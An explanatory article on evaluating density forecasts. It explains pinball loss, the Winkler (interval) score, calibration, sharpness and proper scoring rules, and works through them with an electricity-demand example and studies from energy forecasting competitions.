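# Pinball loss and the Winkler score: what they show about the sharpness, accuracy and tails of a density forecast

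## Density forecasts, calibration and sharpness

Pinball loss and the Winkler score are numerical scores for judging density forecasts. A density forecast gives a probability distribution for a future quantity, rather than the single best guess of a point forecast. The Bank of England issues its inflation forecasts in this form. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, list weather, floods, renewable energy, epidemics and financial risk among the fields where forecasters now routinely issue density forecasts.

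Suppose an electricity utility wants to know how much power its customers will draw at 6 p.m. tomorrow. A point forecast might be 1,060 megawatts (MW). A density forecast might be a normal distribution with a mean of 1,060 MW and a standard deviation of 50 MW. The density forecast is more useful for deciding how much generating capacity to keep in reserve. If the utility can supply 1,150 MW, the density forecast implies a 3.6% chance of a shortfall, which can't be calculated from the point forecast alone.

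### Percentiles and prediction intervals

Forecasters usually write a density forecast as a cumulative distribution function, $F$, where $F(x)$ is the probability that the outcome will be $x$ or less. In the example, $F(1{,}060) = 0.5$ and $F(1{,}150) = 0.964$. The inverse of $F$ gives the quantiles. The quantile at level $\tau$, also called a percentile, is the value below which the outcome falls with probability $\tau$. For tomorrow evening, the 90th percentile ($\tau = 0.9$) is 1,124 MW. A full set of quantiles contains the same information as $F$, so a forecaster can issue a long list of percentiles instead of a formula.

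Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the central $(1-\alpha) \times 100\%$ prediction interval as the range from the quantile at level $\alpha/2$ to the quantile at level $1-\alpha/2$. For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles, here 978 and 1,142 MW. "Central" means that the forecast puts equal probability beyond each end. In a normal distribution the ends are also equally far from the median, but if very cold evenings can raise demand further than anything can lower it, the upper end will be farther from the median.

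### One forecast, one outcome

If demand at six turns out to be 1,130 MW, it falls at the 92nd percentile of the forecast. If the forecast was correct, demand would be at least that high about one evening in twelve. The forecast may therefore have been too low, or it may have been perfect on a slightly unusual evening, and we can't tell which from one observation. With a point forecast, we could at least calculate an error, here 70 MW. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) point out in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that a density forecast is a distribution while the observation is a single number, and that nobody ever observes the true distribution needed for comparison. Waiting doesn't produce more draws from that distribution, because the next evening has different weather and a different forecast.

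The simplest check over many evenings is coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the prediction interval. A 90% interval should contain the outcome on about 900 evenings in 1,000. Short records are weak evidence. Over 30 independent evenings, a correct 90% interval will contain 24 or fewer outcomes about 7% of the time, and an interval with a true coverage of only 80% would contain 24 on average.

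Coverage also combines misses below the interval with misses above it, and it is often useful to separate them. The miss rate at each end is the share of outcomes that fell beyond that end. A correct 90% interval has a miss rate of 5% at each end. An interval with miss rates of 1% at the lower end and 9% at the upper end has the same coverage but sits too low, which would matter a good deal to a utility worried about shortages.

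### Calibration, sharpness and accuracy

Gneiting and colleagues define calibration as the statistical consistency between the forecast distributions and the observations. It is a joint property of the two, and energy papers often call it reliability. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, put the idea another way: a forecast is calibrated if one cannot tell the outcome from a random draw out of the forecast distribution. In its most common form, probabilistic calibration, the condition is that at every level $\tau$ the share of outcomes at or below the forecast quantile settles down to $\tau$ as the record grows:

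$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{y_t \le q_t(\tau)\} \;\to\; \tau \quad \text{for all } \tau \in (0,1),$$

where $y_t$ is the outcome on evening $t$, $q_t(\tau)$ is the forecast quantile for that evening, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Coverage and miss rates check this at two levels. To check all levels at once, forecasters note the percentile at which each outcome landed (0.92 for the evening above) and draw a histogram of these values, known as probability integral transform or PIT values. A calibrated forecaster gets a flat histogram. Forecasts that are too wide give a hump in the middle, forecasts that are too narrow usually give a U, and a steady bias gives a slope.

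Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before any outcome is known. Gneiting and colleagues measure it by the width of the central prediction intervals. Tomorrow's 90% interval is 164 MW wide.

Accuracy is the overall closeness of forecasts to outcomes. A score assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome, and averaging the score over many pairs measures accuracy. Two forecasters' averages are comparable only if both forecast the same events, since some events are harder to predict than others.

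Gneiting and colleagues proposed that a forecaster should maximise the sharpness of a density forecast subject to calibration, and much of the field has since adopted this principle. Among calibrated forecasts, the forecaster should prefer those with the least uncertainty.

A simple model of the utility's evening demand shows why the principle needs both halves. Demand averages 1,000 MW over the long run. Weather, which a good forecaster knows a day ahead, shifts it by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 50 MW. Everything else adds an unpredictable normal error, also with a standard deviation of 50 MW. Tomorrow is cold, which adds 60 MW. An ideal forecaster therefore issues the distribution already described, with mean 1,060 MW and a standard deviation of 50 MW. A climatological forecaster ignores the weather and issues the long-run distribution every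 day, with mean 1,000 MW and a standard deviation of 71 MW. An overconfident forecaster accounts for the weather correctly but claims a standard deviation of 25 MW, half the true figure. The long-run results follow from the normal distribution.

| Forecaster | Tomorrow's 90% interval | Width | Coverage | Miss rate at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 978 to 1,142 MW | 164 MW | 90% | 5% |
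| Climatological | 884 to 1,116 MW | 233 MW | 90% | 5% |
| Overconfident | 1,019 to 1,101 MW | 82 MW | 59% | 20.5% |

The climatological forecaster passes every coverage check but uses no information specific to tomorrow. Its coverage is good only on average over all evenings. On evenings when the weather adds 100 MW to demand, the same interval contains the outcome just 63% of the time, and nearly all the misses are above its upper end. The overconfident forecaster has by far the sharpest intervals, but a utility that relied on them would find demand above the upper end on one evening in five. Sharpness alone is easy to achieve. Pohle (2020) notes in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* that a forecast with no spread is perfectly sharp but may be far from the outcome.

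The ideal and climatological forecasters come from a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, with 50 MW as the unit. Over 10,000 rounds, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes with a width of 3.29, and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7% with a width of 4.65. The simulation also included two deliberately distorted forecasters. One of them, taken from an earlier example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, has a wrong mean or a wrong spread each day, but the errors nearly cancel over time. All four PIT histograms were essentially flat, so checking calibration alone could not identify the ideal forecaster. This was the main reason Gneiting and colleagues asked forecasters to look at sharpness too.

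Forecasts of real data can also have similar coverage but differ in sharpness. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border of Oregon and Washington. The 90% intervals covered 89.2% of observations for a method that extrapolates from the latest reading, 90.4% for a standard time-series model, and 88.4% for a model that also used readings from nearby weather towers. The third model's coverage was slightly further from 90% than the others', but its intervals were the narrowest, averaging 5.31 metres per second, against 6.55 for the time-series model and 7.51 for the extrapolation.

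### Proper scores

Ranking forecasters by two properties is awkward when one forecaster wins on calibration and another on sharpness. A single score avoids the difficulty, provided that it is proper. Write $S(F, y)$ for the penalty when the forecast is $F$ and the outcome is $y$, so that lower is better. The score is proper if, whenever the outcome really follows a distribution $G$, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than $G$ itself:

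$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}\, S(G, Y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}\, S(F, Y) \quad \text{for all } F \text{ and } G.$$

A proper score is strictly proper if only the true distribution $G$ minimizes the expected score. For a forecaster who issues just a quantile or an interval, a score is proper if the true quantile or interval has the best expected score. Under a proper score, forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe.

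An improper score can reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe, and this is sometimes hard to see from the formula. The linear score, which equals the forecast density at the outcome, is improper even though a good forecast should put high density there. Suppose a forecaster believes that demand is normally distributed with a mean of 1,060 MW and a standard deviation of 50 MW, but reports a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of $s$. The expected score is $1/\sqrt{2\pi(50^2 + s^2)}$, which grows as $s$ shrinks. A forecaster who claims near-certainty can expect a score about 41% higher than by reporting honestly.

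Gneiting and Raftery compared scores on 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each made up of five runs of a weather model. The runs were too close together, and the typical error of their average was 1.55 times what their spread implied. They then built normal forecasts around the average of the five runs, multiplied the spread by an adjustable factor, and found the factor that gave the best result on each score. For four proper scores, the best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41, which corrected the overconfidence. For the linear score, which is improper, it was 0.05, and for a related score that meteorologists had used to assess such forecasts, it was 0.02. A researcher who relied on either of these last two scores would have concluded that the forecasts had almost no uncertainty.

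Propriety guarantees that no forecast has a better expected score than the ideal one, but not that the other forecasts are ranked by calibration. One widely used proper score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome and, for demand, is measured in megawatts. In the utility example, its expected value is 28.2 MW for the ideal forecaster, 30.5 MW for the overconfident one and 39.9 MW for the climatological one. The ideal forecaster has the lowest value, as propriety requires. The overconfident forecaster comes second, although its 90% intervals miss 41% of the time, because knowing the weather lowers its expected CRPS by more than its overconfidence raises it.

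Under a strict reading of "sharpness subject to calibration", the overconfident forecaster would have been ruled out at the first step. Theoretical criticism of the principle has arrived at roughly the same problem. Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, objected that the four-forecaster simulation is unrealistic in some respects. Tsyplakov (2011) replied in *Evaluating density forecasts: a comment*. As Pohle recounts, Tsyplakov proved the principle for forecasts that meet a more demanding condition, autocalibration, which requires that outcomes follow a given distribution on the occasions when the forecaster issues it. Tsyplakov also doubted that the result has much practical use, because real forecasts hardly ever meet this condition. Pohle adds that forecasters often have to choose between using more information, at the risk of some miscalibration, and leaving it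 out to be safe, and that the principle doesn't settle this choice.

It is sensible to report a proper score and check calibration separately. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) does this because a forecaster may get a good score through "gains in sharpness at the expense of calibration".

The choice of score also matters because all real forecasters are imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

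Pinball loss and the Winkler score are both proper, but each applies to only part of the distribution. Pinball loss measures the distance between one forecast quantile and the outcome, with different weights for outcomes above and below the quantile. The Winkler score is the width of one central prediction interval, plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside it. The definitions don't make it obvious how much a low value reflects sharp forecasts and how much accurate ones, or whether intervals that miss too often can still score low.

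The pinball profile plots the mean pinball loss against the percentile, usually from the 1st to the 99th. Some energy forecasters take a profile that is symmetric around the median as a sign that the forecast has captured both the upper and lower tails of demand well. That inference is valid only if a forecast with a badly wrong tail produces a lopsided profile.

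## The pinball loss at one percentile and across all of them

The pinball loss scores one forecast quantile against one outcome. Write $q$ for the forecast quantile at level $\tau$ and $y$ for the outcome. Then

$$L_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

A lower loss is better, and it is zero only when the outcome equals the forecast quantile. The loss has the same unit as the outcome, so losses for electricity demand are in megawatts. Statisticians also call it the quantile loss or, because its graph looks like a lopsided tick, the check function.

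Suppose a small town's forecaster puts the 90th percentile of evening demand at 120 MW. If demand turns out to be 130 MW, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 MW. If demand is 110 MW, the loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 MW. Demand should exceed the 90th percentile only about one evening in ten, and the larger weight on those evenings makes up for their rarity. At the 10th percentile the weights swap. If that forecast is 80 MW, the loss is 1 MW when demand is 90 MW and 9 MW when demand is 70 MW.

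### Why the true quantile has the lowest expected loss

Suppose demand was above the forecast 90th percentile on 20 evenings out of 100, twice as often as it should have been. Raising every forecast by 1 MW would have reduced the pinball loss by 0.9 MW on each of those 20 evenings and increased it by 0.1 MW on each of the other 80, ignoring any evening when demand was within 1 MW of the forecast. The total loss would have fallen by 18 − 8 = 10 MW. Further increases would keep lowering the total until demand exceeded the forecast on only 10 evenings, when the reduction and the increase would both be 9 MW.

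The general proof is the same argument in calculus. For this calculation, let $F$ be the true distribution of the outcome. The expected loss of a forecast $q$ is

$$R(q)=\tau\int_q^{\infty}(y-q)\,dF(y)+(1-\tau)\int_{-\infty}^{q}(q-y)\,dF(y).$$

Raising $q$ slightly reduces the first term at the rate $\tau(1-F(q))$ and increases the second at the rate $(1-\tau)F(q)$, so

$$R'(q)=(1-\tau)F(q)-\tau(1-F(q))=F(q)-\tau.$$

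The derivative of the expected loss is negative below the true quantile and positive above it, so the minimum is where $F(q)=\tau$. If $F$ equals $\tau$ across a gap where outcomes never fall, every point in the gap is a $\tau$-quantile and has the same expected loss. *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (2011) proves that the minimisers are exactly the set of $\tau$-quantiles, even when the distribution has jumps.

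The derivative depends only on the share of outcomes on each side of $q$, not on their distance from $q$. Koenker (2016), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, makes the same point about the median, which doesn't change when probability above it moves, as long as none crosses to the other side. But the loss does depend on distance. An outcome 200 MW above the 90th percentile has a loss of 180 MW and an outcome 20 MW above it has a loss of 18 MW, although each counts as one miss.

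The pinball loss can also measure a real cost. Suppose a utility must commit generating capacity the day before, and each megawatt it is short costs nine times as much as each megawatt that sits idle. Its bill is then proportional to the pinball loss at $\tau = 0.9$, and the cheapest commitment on average is the 90th percentile of demand. Arellano (2009), in *Quantile methods*, describes the quantile as the best choice for a decision-maker with this kind of asymmetric linear loss.

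### What a misplaced quantile costs

Integrating the derivative gives the cost of being wrong. If $q^*$ is the true quantile, a forecast of $q$ has an excess expected loss of

$$R(q)-R(q^*)=\int_{q^*}^{q}\bigl(F(y)-\tau\bigr)\,dy\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,f(q^*)\,(q-q^*)^2,$$

where $f$ is the density of the outcome. The approximation holds because $F(y)-\tau$ is zero at $q^*$ and at first grows in a nearly straight line with slope $f(q^*)$. Small errors are therefore very cheap, and doubling an error roughly quadruples its cost. The same error also costs less where outcomes are sparse, as they are far out in the tails.

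On the cold evening described earlier, the true 90th percentile of demand is 1,124 MW, and its expected loss is 8.8 MW. If the forecaster says 1,104 MW instead, the expected loss rises by 0.70 MW according to the approximation and by exactly 0.83 MW. A forecast that is 20 MW too high adds 0.59 MW, because the density is lower on that side. The low forecast is a serious mistake for anyone planning reserves, since demand will exceed it 19% of the time instead of 10%, but its expected loss is only 9% higher than that of the true quantile.

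Two works on conformal prediction, a family of methods for building prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage, turn the approximation into firm bounds. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) shows that the excess loss is at least half the minimum density times the squared error. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) bounds the error in probability instead. If the density never exceeds $M$, then

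$$|F(q)-\tau|\le\sqrt{2M\,\bigl(R(q)-R(q^*)\bigr)}.$$

For the forecast of 1,104 MW, this gives an error in the miss rate of at most 11.5 percentage points, and the true error is 8.9. So an excess loss close to zero guarantees a nearly correct miss rate, at least for outcomes whose density has a known maximum.

Nobody observes the excess loss. A forecaster whose average loss at the 90th percentile is 9.6 MW can't tell from that number whether 0.8 MW of it is avoidable. The same average could come from a slightly wrong quantile on this series or from a perfect quantile on a slightly more variable series.

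### Other proper scores for a quantile

Pinball loss is one member of a larger family. Gneiting and Raftery proved that a score for the quantile at level $\tau$ is proper if, written as a penalty and up to a term that depends only on the outcome, it has the form

$$\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{y\le q\}-\tau\bigr)\bigl(s(q)-s(y)\bigr)$$

for some nondecreasing function $s$. Choosing $s(x)=x$ gives the pinball loss. The family makes sense because of a property that Arellano's notes set out: a nondecreasing transformation of the outcome carries its quantiles along with it. The 90th percentile of the logarithm of demand is the logarithm of the 90th percentile of demand. Every score in the family is therefore a pinball loss computed after transforming both the forecast and the outcome.

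With a logarithm, for example, the score depends on the ratio of the outcome to the forecast. A forecast of 120 MW and an outcome of 130 MW give a penalty of 0.072, as do 1,200 and 1,300 MW. This version is equally proper, and a forecaster who cares about percentage errors might well prefer it.

Cervera and Muñoz asked in 1996 whether scores with a linear $s$ were the only proper ones. Gneiting and Raftery showed that they are not, but did not know whether their own family of scores included every proper one. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) uses results by Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000) to show that, under some technical conditions, all scores consistent for a quantile (the equivalent of proper for a point forecast) belong to this family.

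Scores in the family can rank imperfect forecasts differently, so *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) proposes a check called a Murphy diagram. It uses the simplest $s$, a single jump at a threshold $\theta$, which penalizes a forecast only when $\theta$ lies between the forecast and the outcome. The diagram plots each forecaster's average penalty against $\theta$. If one forecaster's curve is nowhere above another's, that forecaster does at least as well under every score in the family, including pinball loss. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the score.

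### From fitting quantiles to judging forecasts

Statisticians first used this loss to estimate quantiles from data they already had. Koenker traces the idea back at least to Edgeworth in 1888, and notes that Fox and Rubin studied the sample quantile under the same loss in 1964. *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) extended it from estimating a single number to fitting a linear model. The utility could use this method to model the 90th percentile of demand as a linear function of temperature and the day of the week, choosing the coefficients that minimise the total pinball loss over past evenings.

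A model fitted this way has nearly the right miss rate on the data used to fit it. Koenker shows that if $N$ of $n$ observations lie strictly below the fitted quantile of a model with $p$ coefficients, including the intercept, then $\tau$ is between $N/n$ and $(N+p)/n$, barring ties. With 1,000 past evenings and five coefficients, between 895 and 900 of the evenings will be below the fitted 90th percentile, whether or not the model predicts well. A fair test therefore needs evenings that were not used to fit the model.

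Gneiting and Raftery credit Koenker and Machado (1999) with using the pinball loss to measure how well a model fits its own data, and Taylor (1999) with using it to judge forecasts of new data.

The Global Energy Forecasting Competitions made the pinball loss a standard in energy forecasting. The 2012 competition asked for point forecasts and attracted hundreds of participants to two tracks, on electricity load and wind power (Hong, Pinson and Fan, 2013, *Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012*). The 2014 competition asked for distributions. *Probabilistic energy forecasting* lists its four tracks as load, price, wind and solar. According to the announcement reposted in R-bloggers' *Global energy forecasting competitions*, entrants had to supply every percentile from the 1st to the 99th, and the organisers averaged the pinball loss over all percentiles and time periods.

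Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron (2022), in *Forecasting Electricity Prices*, say that probabilistic forecasting was not part of the mainstream literature on electricity prices until this competition. By their count, even in 2022 no more than 15% of articles on electricity price forecasting dealt with intervals or distributions. The top two teams in the price track used variants of quantile regression averaging, which combines several point forecasts with weights chosen to minimise the pinball loss. They therefore trained on the same function that the organisers used for scoring. Later contests also used the pinball loss for scoring, including one on wind power in Sweden that Browell et al. (2020) describe in *Quantile combination for the EEM20 wind power forecasting competition*.

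### The pinball profile

A forecaster who issues 99 percentiles has 99 losses for each outcome. On the cold evening, when demand came in at 1,130 MW, some of the losses were:

| Percentile | Forecast quantile | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 996 MW | 13.4 MW |
| 25th | 1,026 MW | 25.9 MW |
| 50th | 1,060 MW | 35.0 MW |
| 75th | 1,094 MW | 27.2 MW |
| 90th | 1,124 MW | 5.3 MW |
| 99th | 1,176 MW | 0.5 MW |

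These losses fall almost to zero near the 92nd percentile, where the outcome landed, and on another evening the low point would be somewhere else. Averaging over $T$ evenings smooths this out and gives the pinball profile,

$$\bar L_\tau=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_\tau\bigl(q_t(\tau),y_t\bigr),\qquad \tau=0.01,\,0.02,\,\dots,\,0.99.$$

At $\tau=0.5$ both weights are one half, so the loss is half the absolute error. In the table, the median missed by 70 MW, so its loss is 35 MW. Doubling the profile's value at the 50th percentile therefore gives the mean absolute error of the median, a standard measure for point forecasts.

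The losses at other percentiles are not as simple to interpret. The weights alone make losses small at the extreme percentiles, and even a perfect forecast has a much lower loss there than near the median. A loss of 0.5 MW at the 99th percentile and 35 MW at the median therefore doesn't mean that the 99th percentile was forecast better.

### The average over all percentiles

Many energy studies reduce the profile to one number. *Neural Network Middle-Term Probabilistic Forecasting of Daily Power Consumption* (2020) calls it the average pinball loss and computes it over the 99 percentiles from the 1st to the 99th:

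$$\text{APL}=\frac1{99}\sum_{i=1}^{99}\bar L_{i/100}.$$

Twice this average is close to the CRPS, the score for whole distributions introduced earlier. With $F$ once more standing for the forecast distribution, and $Q$ for its quantile function, the CRPS and its link to pinball loss are

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\bigr)^2dx=2\int_0^1L_\tau\bigl(Q(\tau),y\bigr)\,d\tau.$$

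*Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021) credits the second form to Laio and Tamea (2007). To see why the two agree, split the integral over percentiles at the outcome, as *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a machine-learning model for tabular data, does:

$$2\int_0^1L_\tau\,d\tau=\int_0^{F(y)}2\tau\,\bigl(y-Q(\tau)\bigr)\,d\tau+\int_{F(y)}^1 2(1-\tau)\,\bigl(Q(\tau)-y\bigr)\,d\tau.$$

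Integrating by parts turns the first piece into the integral of $F(x)^2$ over all values of $x$ below $y$, and the second into the integral of $(1-F(x))^2$ over all values above $y$. The sum of these two integrals is the definition of the CRPS.

The link also allows a comparison with point forecasts. A point forecast is a distribution whose percentiles are all the same number, so its CRPS equals the absolute error, as Gneiting and Raftery point out. On the evening when demand was 1,130 MW, a point forecast of 1,060 MW has a CRPS of 70 MW. The density forecast centred on the same number has a CRPS of 45.5 MW, because it gives some probability to values near the outcome.

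In practice, forecasters replace the integral with a sum over a grid of percentiles, and the choice of grid affects the result. *Probabilistic Load Forecasting via Point Forecast Feature Integration* (2019) averages over 19 levels, from 0.05 to 0.95. For the ideal forecaster in the utility example, the average loss is 14.1 MW over all levels, 14.2 MW over 99 percentiles and 14.8 MW over those 19 levels. The 19-level average is higher because it leaves out more of the extreme percentiles, where losses are small. A study using 19 levels would report an average about 4% higher than a study using 99 percentiles, even if the forecasts and outcomes were the same.

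Papers also differ in where they put the factor of 2. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) includes it in each quantile score, so it writes the CRPS as the plain integral of those scores. Anyone comparing published figures needs to know which convention each paper uses.

### What the average hides

The average pinball loss across percentiles doesn't show where in the distribution a forecast went wrong. Suppose two forecasters predict demand on cold evenings. The first places every percentile above the median 20% too close to it and gets the lower half right, while the second makes the same error below the median and gets the upper half right. Their average losses are the same, about half a percent above the ideal forecaster's. But demand exceeds the first forecaster's 95th percentile on 9.4% of evenings instead of 5%, so a utility worried about shortages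 would much prefer the second. The losses at individual percentiles do differ. At the 95th percentile, the expected loss is 5.5 MW for the first forecaster and 5.2 MW for the second.

Averaging over time has a similar effect. Suppose demand has a standard deviation of 50 MW around its forecast during peak hours and 10 MW at night, and the record contains equal numbers of peak and night hours. Cutting the night-time loss by 10% lowers the overall average by 1.7%, while cutting the peak loss by 10% lowers it by 8.3%. The utility may want this weighting, since peak hours matter more to it, but it should choose it deliberately.

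Weighting the percentiles equally is a convention, and a forecaster can choose other weights. Gneiting and Raftery note that a weighted average of proper quantile scores is still proper, so a utility could give the upper percentiles more weight than the lower ones.

### Comparing losses across units and series

Multiplying every forecast and outcome by a positive constant multiplies the pinball loss by the same constant. A loss of 9 MW becomes 9,000 in kilowatts, and a large country can have a higher loss in megawatts than a small town even if its forecasts are far better. Dividing the loss by the average level of the series corrects for scale, but series at the same level can still differ in how hard they are to predict.

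*Distributional Modeling and Forecasting of Natural Gas Prices* (Berrisch and Ziel, 2021), for example, studied two European gas contracts from 2011 to 2020, one for delivery the next day and one for delivery the next month. Their average prices were nearly identical, at 20.15 and 20.25 euros per megawatt-hour. The daily price changes had a standard deviation of 0.86 for the day-ahead contract and 0.42 for the month-ahead one, but most of that gap comes from a few enormous spikes, including a one-day fall of more than 20 euros. The middle half of the daily changes spanned 0.44 and 0.39, so on ordinary days the two were almost equally variable. Dividing by the standard deviation would therefore not make the losses comparable either, because it would rate the two forecasts as equally good when the day-ahead loss was about twice as large.

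A better approach is to compare each forecast with a reference forecast of the same outcomes. Berrisch and Ziel report that their models lowered the CRPS by 13% for day-ahead prices and 9% for month-ahead prices, relative to the best existing model they tested. Gneiting and Raftery describe the general version, called a skill score. For pinball loss, where a forecast that hit every outcome exactly would have a loss of zero, it is

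$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{average loss of the forecast}}{\text{average loss of the reference}}.$$

Skill scores have no units, but they still depend on the series. In the utility example, the ideal forecaster has a skill of 29% across all percentiles, measured against the climatological forecaster. That is the highest skill possible without knowing the unpredictable part of demand in advance, and it would be lower on a series where weather mattered less. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for one such score for yes-or-no events, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

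## The Winkler score and its link to pinball loss

Many forecasters issue a prediction interval instead of a long list of percentiles. The Winkler score, or interval score, judges the interval by its width and by how far the outcome falls outside it. For a central $(1-\alpha)\times 100\%$ interval with lower end $l$ and upper end $u$, and an outcome $y$, the score is

$$W_\alpha(l,u;y)=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\}+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

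A lower score is better, and the score has the same unit as the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% interval of 80 to 120 MW for a small town's evening demand. If demand falls inside the interval, the score is the interval's width, 40 MW. Here $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each megawatt by which demand misses the interval adds 20 MW to the score. If demand is 125 MW, the score is 40 + 20 × 5 = 140 MW.

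The factor $2/\alpha$ makes the score proper, by the same balancing argument as for the pinball loss. Raising the upper end by 1 MW adds 1 MW to the width every evening and takes 20 MW off the penalty on each evening when demand is above it. These effects cancel on average when demand is above the upper end on 5% of evenings, so the best upper end is the 95th percentile. Likewise, the best lower end is the 5th percentile.

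Gneiting and Raftery trace the score back at least to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. Hamill and Wilks used an equivalent score for 50% intervals in 1995 and remarked that they could see no obvious way to game it, which is right because the score is proper.

### Two meanings of α

In the formula, $\alpha$ is the probability that the forecast assigns to values outside the interval. Some papers instead describe $\alpha$ as the probability inside it. *Probabilistic Load Forecasting via Point Forecast Feature Integration* calls $\alpha$ the confidence level of the interval, but its formula still has the penalty factor $2/\alpha$. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) describes $\alpha_k$ as the nominal coverage level of a $(1-\alpha_k)\times 100\%$ interval.

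Anyone who took these descriptions literally would put $\alpha=0.9$ into the formula for a 90% interval. The penalty factor would then be 2.2 instead of 20, and an outcome of 125 MW would score 51 MW instead of 140 MW. The mistaken score would also favour the wrong interval, from the 45th to the 55th percentile, because with a factor of 2.2, widening the interval at either end lowers the expected score only while demand has more than a 45% chance of falling beyond that end.

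### The score as a sum of two pinball losses

The ends of a central interval are forecast quantiles at levels $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$, so each has a pinball loss. The Winkler score is the sum of these two losses multiplied by $2/\alpha$:

$$W_\alpha(l,u;y)=\frac{2}{\alpha}\Bigl[L_{\alpha/2}(l,y)+L_{1-\alpha/2}(u,y)\Bigr].$$

To prove this, take an outcome inside the interval first. It is above $l$ and below $u$, and both losses have the small weight $\alpha/2$:

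$$\frac{\alpha}{2}(y-l)+\frac{\alpha}{2}(u-y)=\frac{\alpha}{2}(u-l).$$

Multiplying by $2/\alpha$ gives the width. If the outcome is above $u$, the loss at the upper end has the large weight instead, and the sum is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}(y-l)+\Bigl(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Bigr)(y-u)=\frac{\alpha}{2}(u-l)+(y-u).$$

Multiplying by $2/\alpha$ gives the width plus the penalty. An outcome below $l$ works the same way with the ends swapped. In the small town, an outcome of 125 MW has a pinball loss of 0.05 × 45 = 2.25 MW at the lower end and 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 MW at the upper end. The Winkler score is therefore 20 × (2.25 + 4.75) = 140 MW.

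Papers that define the quantile score as twice the pinball loss write the factor as $1/\alpha$. *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025), the documentation of a widely used software package, follows this convention.

Because of this identity, readers can calculate the Winkler score of a study's 90% interval from its pinball losses at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The Winkler score alone doesn't show which tail is wrong, because it adds the losses from both tails together.

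On the cold evening described earlier, the true 90% interval is 978 to 1,142 MW. Suppose two forecasters both get the width right, but the first places the interval 20 MW too low and the second 20 MW too high. Demand exceeds the first forecaster's upper end 10.7% of the time and the second's only 2.0% of the time. Yet both have an expected Winkler score of 223 MW, compared with 206 MW for the ideal forecaster.

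The pinball profile does distinguish the two forecasters. The first forecaster's expected loss is 5.5 MW at the 5th percentile and 5.7 MW at the 95th, and the second's losses are the other way round. The ideal forecaster's loss is 5.2 MW at both. The gap between the two tails is small, though, and could easily be missed in a short record.

### Scores at several levels

Raw Winkler scores are not comparable between intervals issued at different levels. The table gives expected values for the ideal forecaster on the cold evening.

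| Interval | Width | Expected Winkler score | Expected score × α/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67 MW | 127 MW | 31.8 MW |
| 80% | 128 MW | 175 MW | 17.5 MW |
| 90% | 164 MW | 206 MW | 10.3 MW |
| 98% | 233 MW | 267 MW | 2.7 MW |

All four intervals come from the same perfect forecast. The score rises with the level because wider intervals add more to it and the rare misses carry a heavier penalty. A study that scores 80% intervals, such as *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026), would therefore tend to report lower values than one that scores 90% intervals, even if its forecasts were no better.

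The last column multiplies each score by $\alpha/2$, which turns it back into the sum of two pinball losses. The weighted interval score (WIS) uses these weights to combine several intervals. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it for $K$ central intervals and the median $m$ as

$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,W_{\alpha_k}(l_k,u_k;y)\right).$$

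Substituting the identity for each interval shows that this is an average of pinball losses over all $2K+1$ quantiles, times two:

$$\text{WIS}=\frac{2}{2K+1}\sum_{j=1}^{2K+1}L_{\tau_j}(q_{\tau_j},y).$$

With many evenly spaced levels, the weighted interval score (WIS) approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Both scores equal the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. The 2014 energy forecasting competition averaged pinball losses over 99 percentiles, which gives exactly half the WIS.

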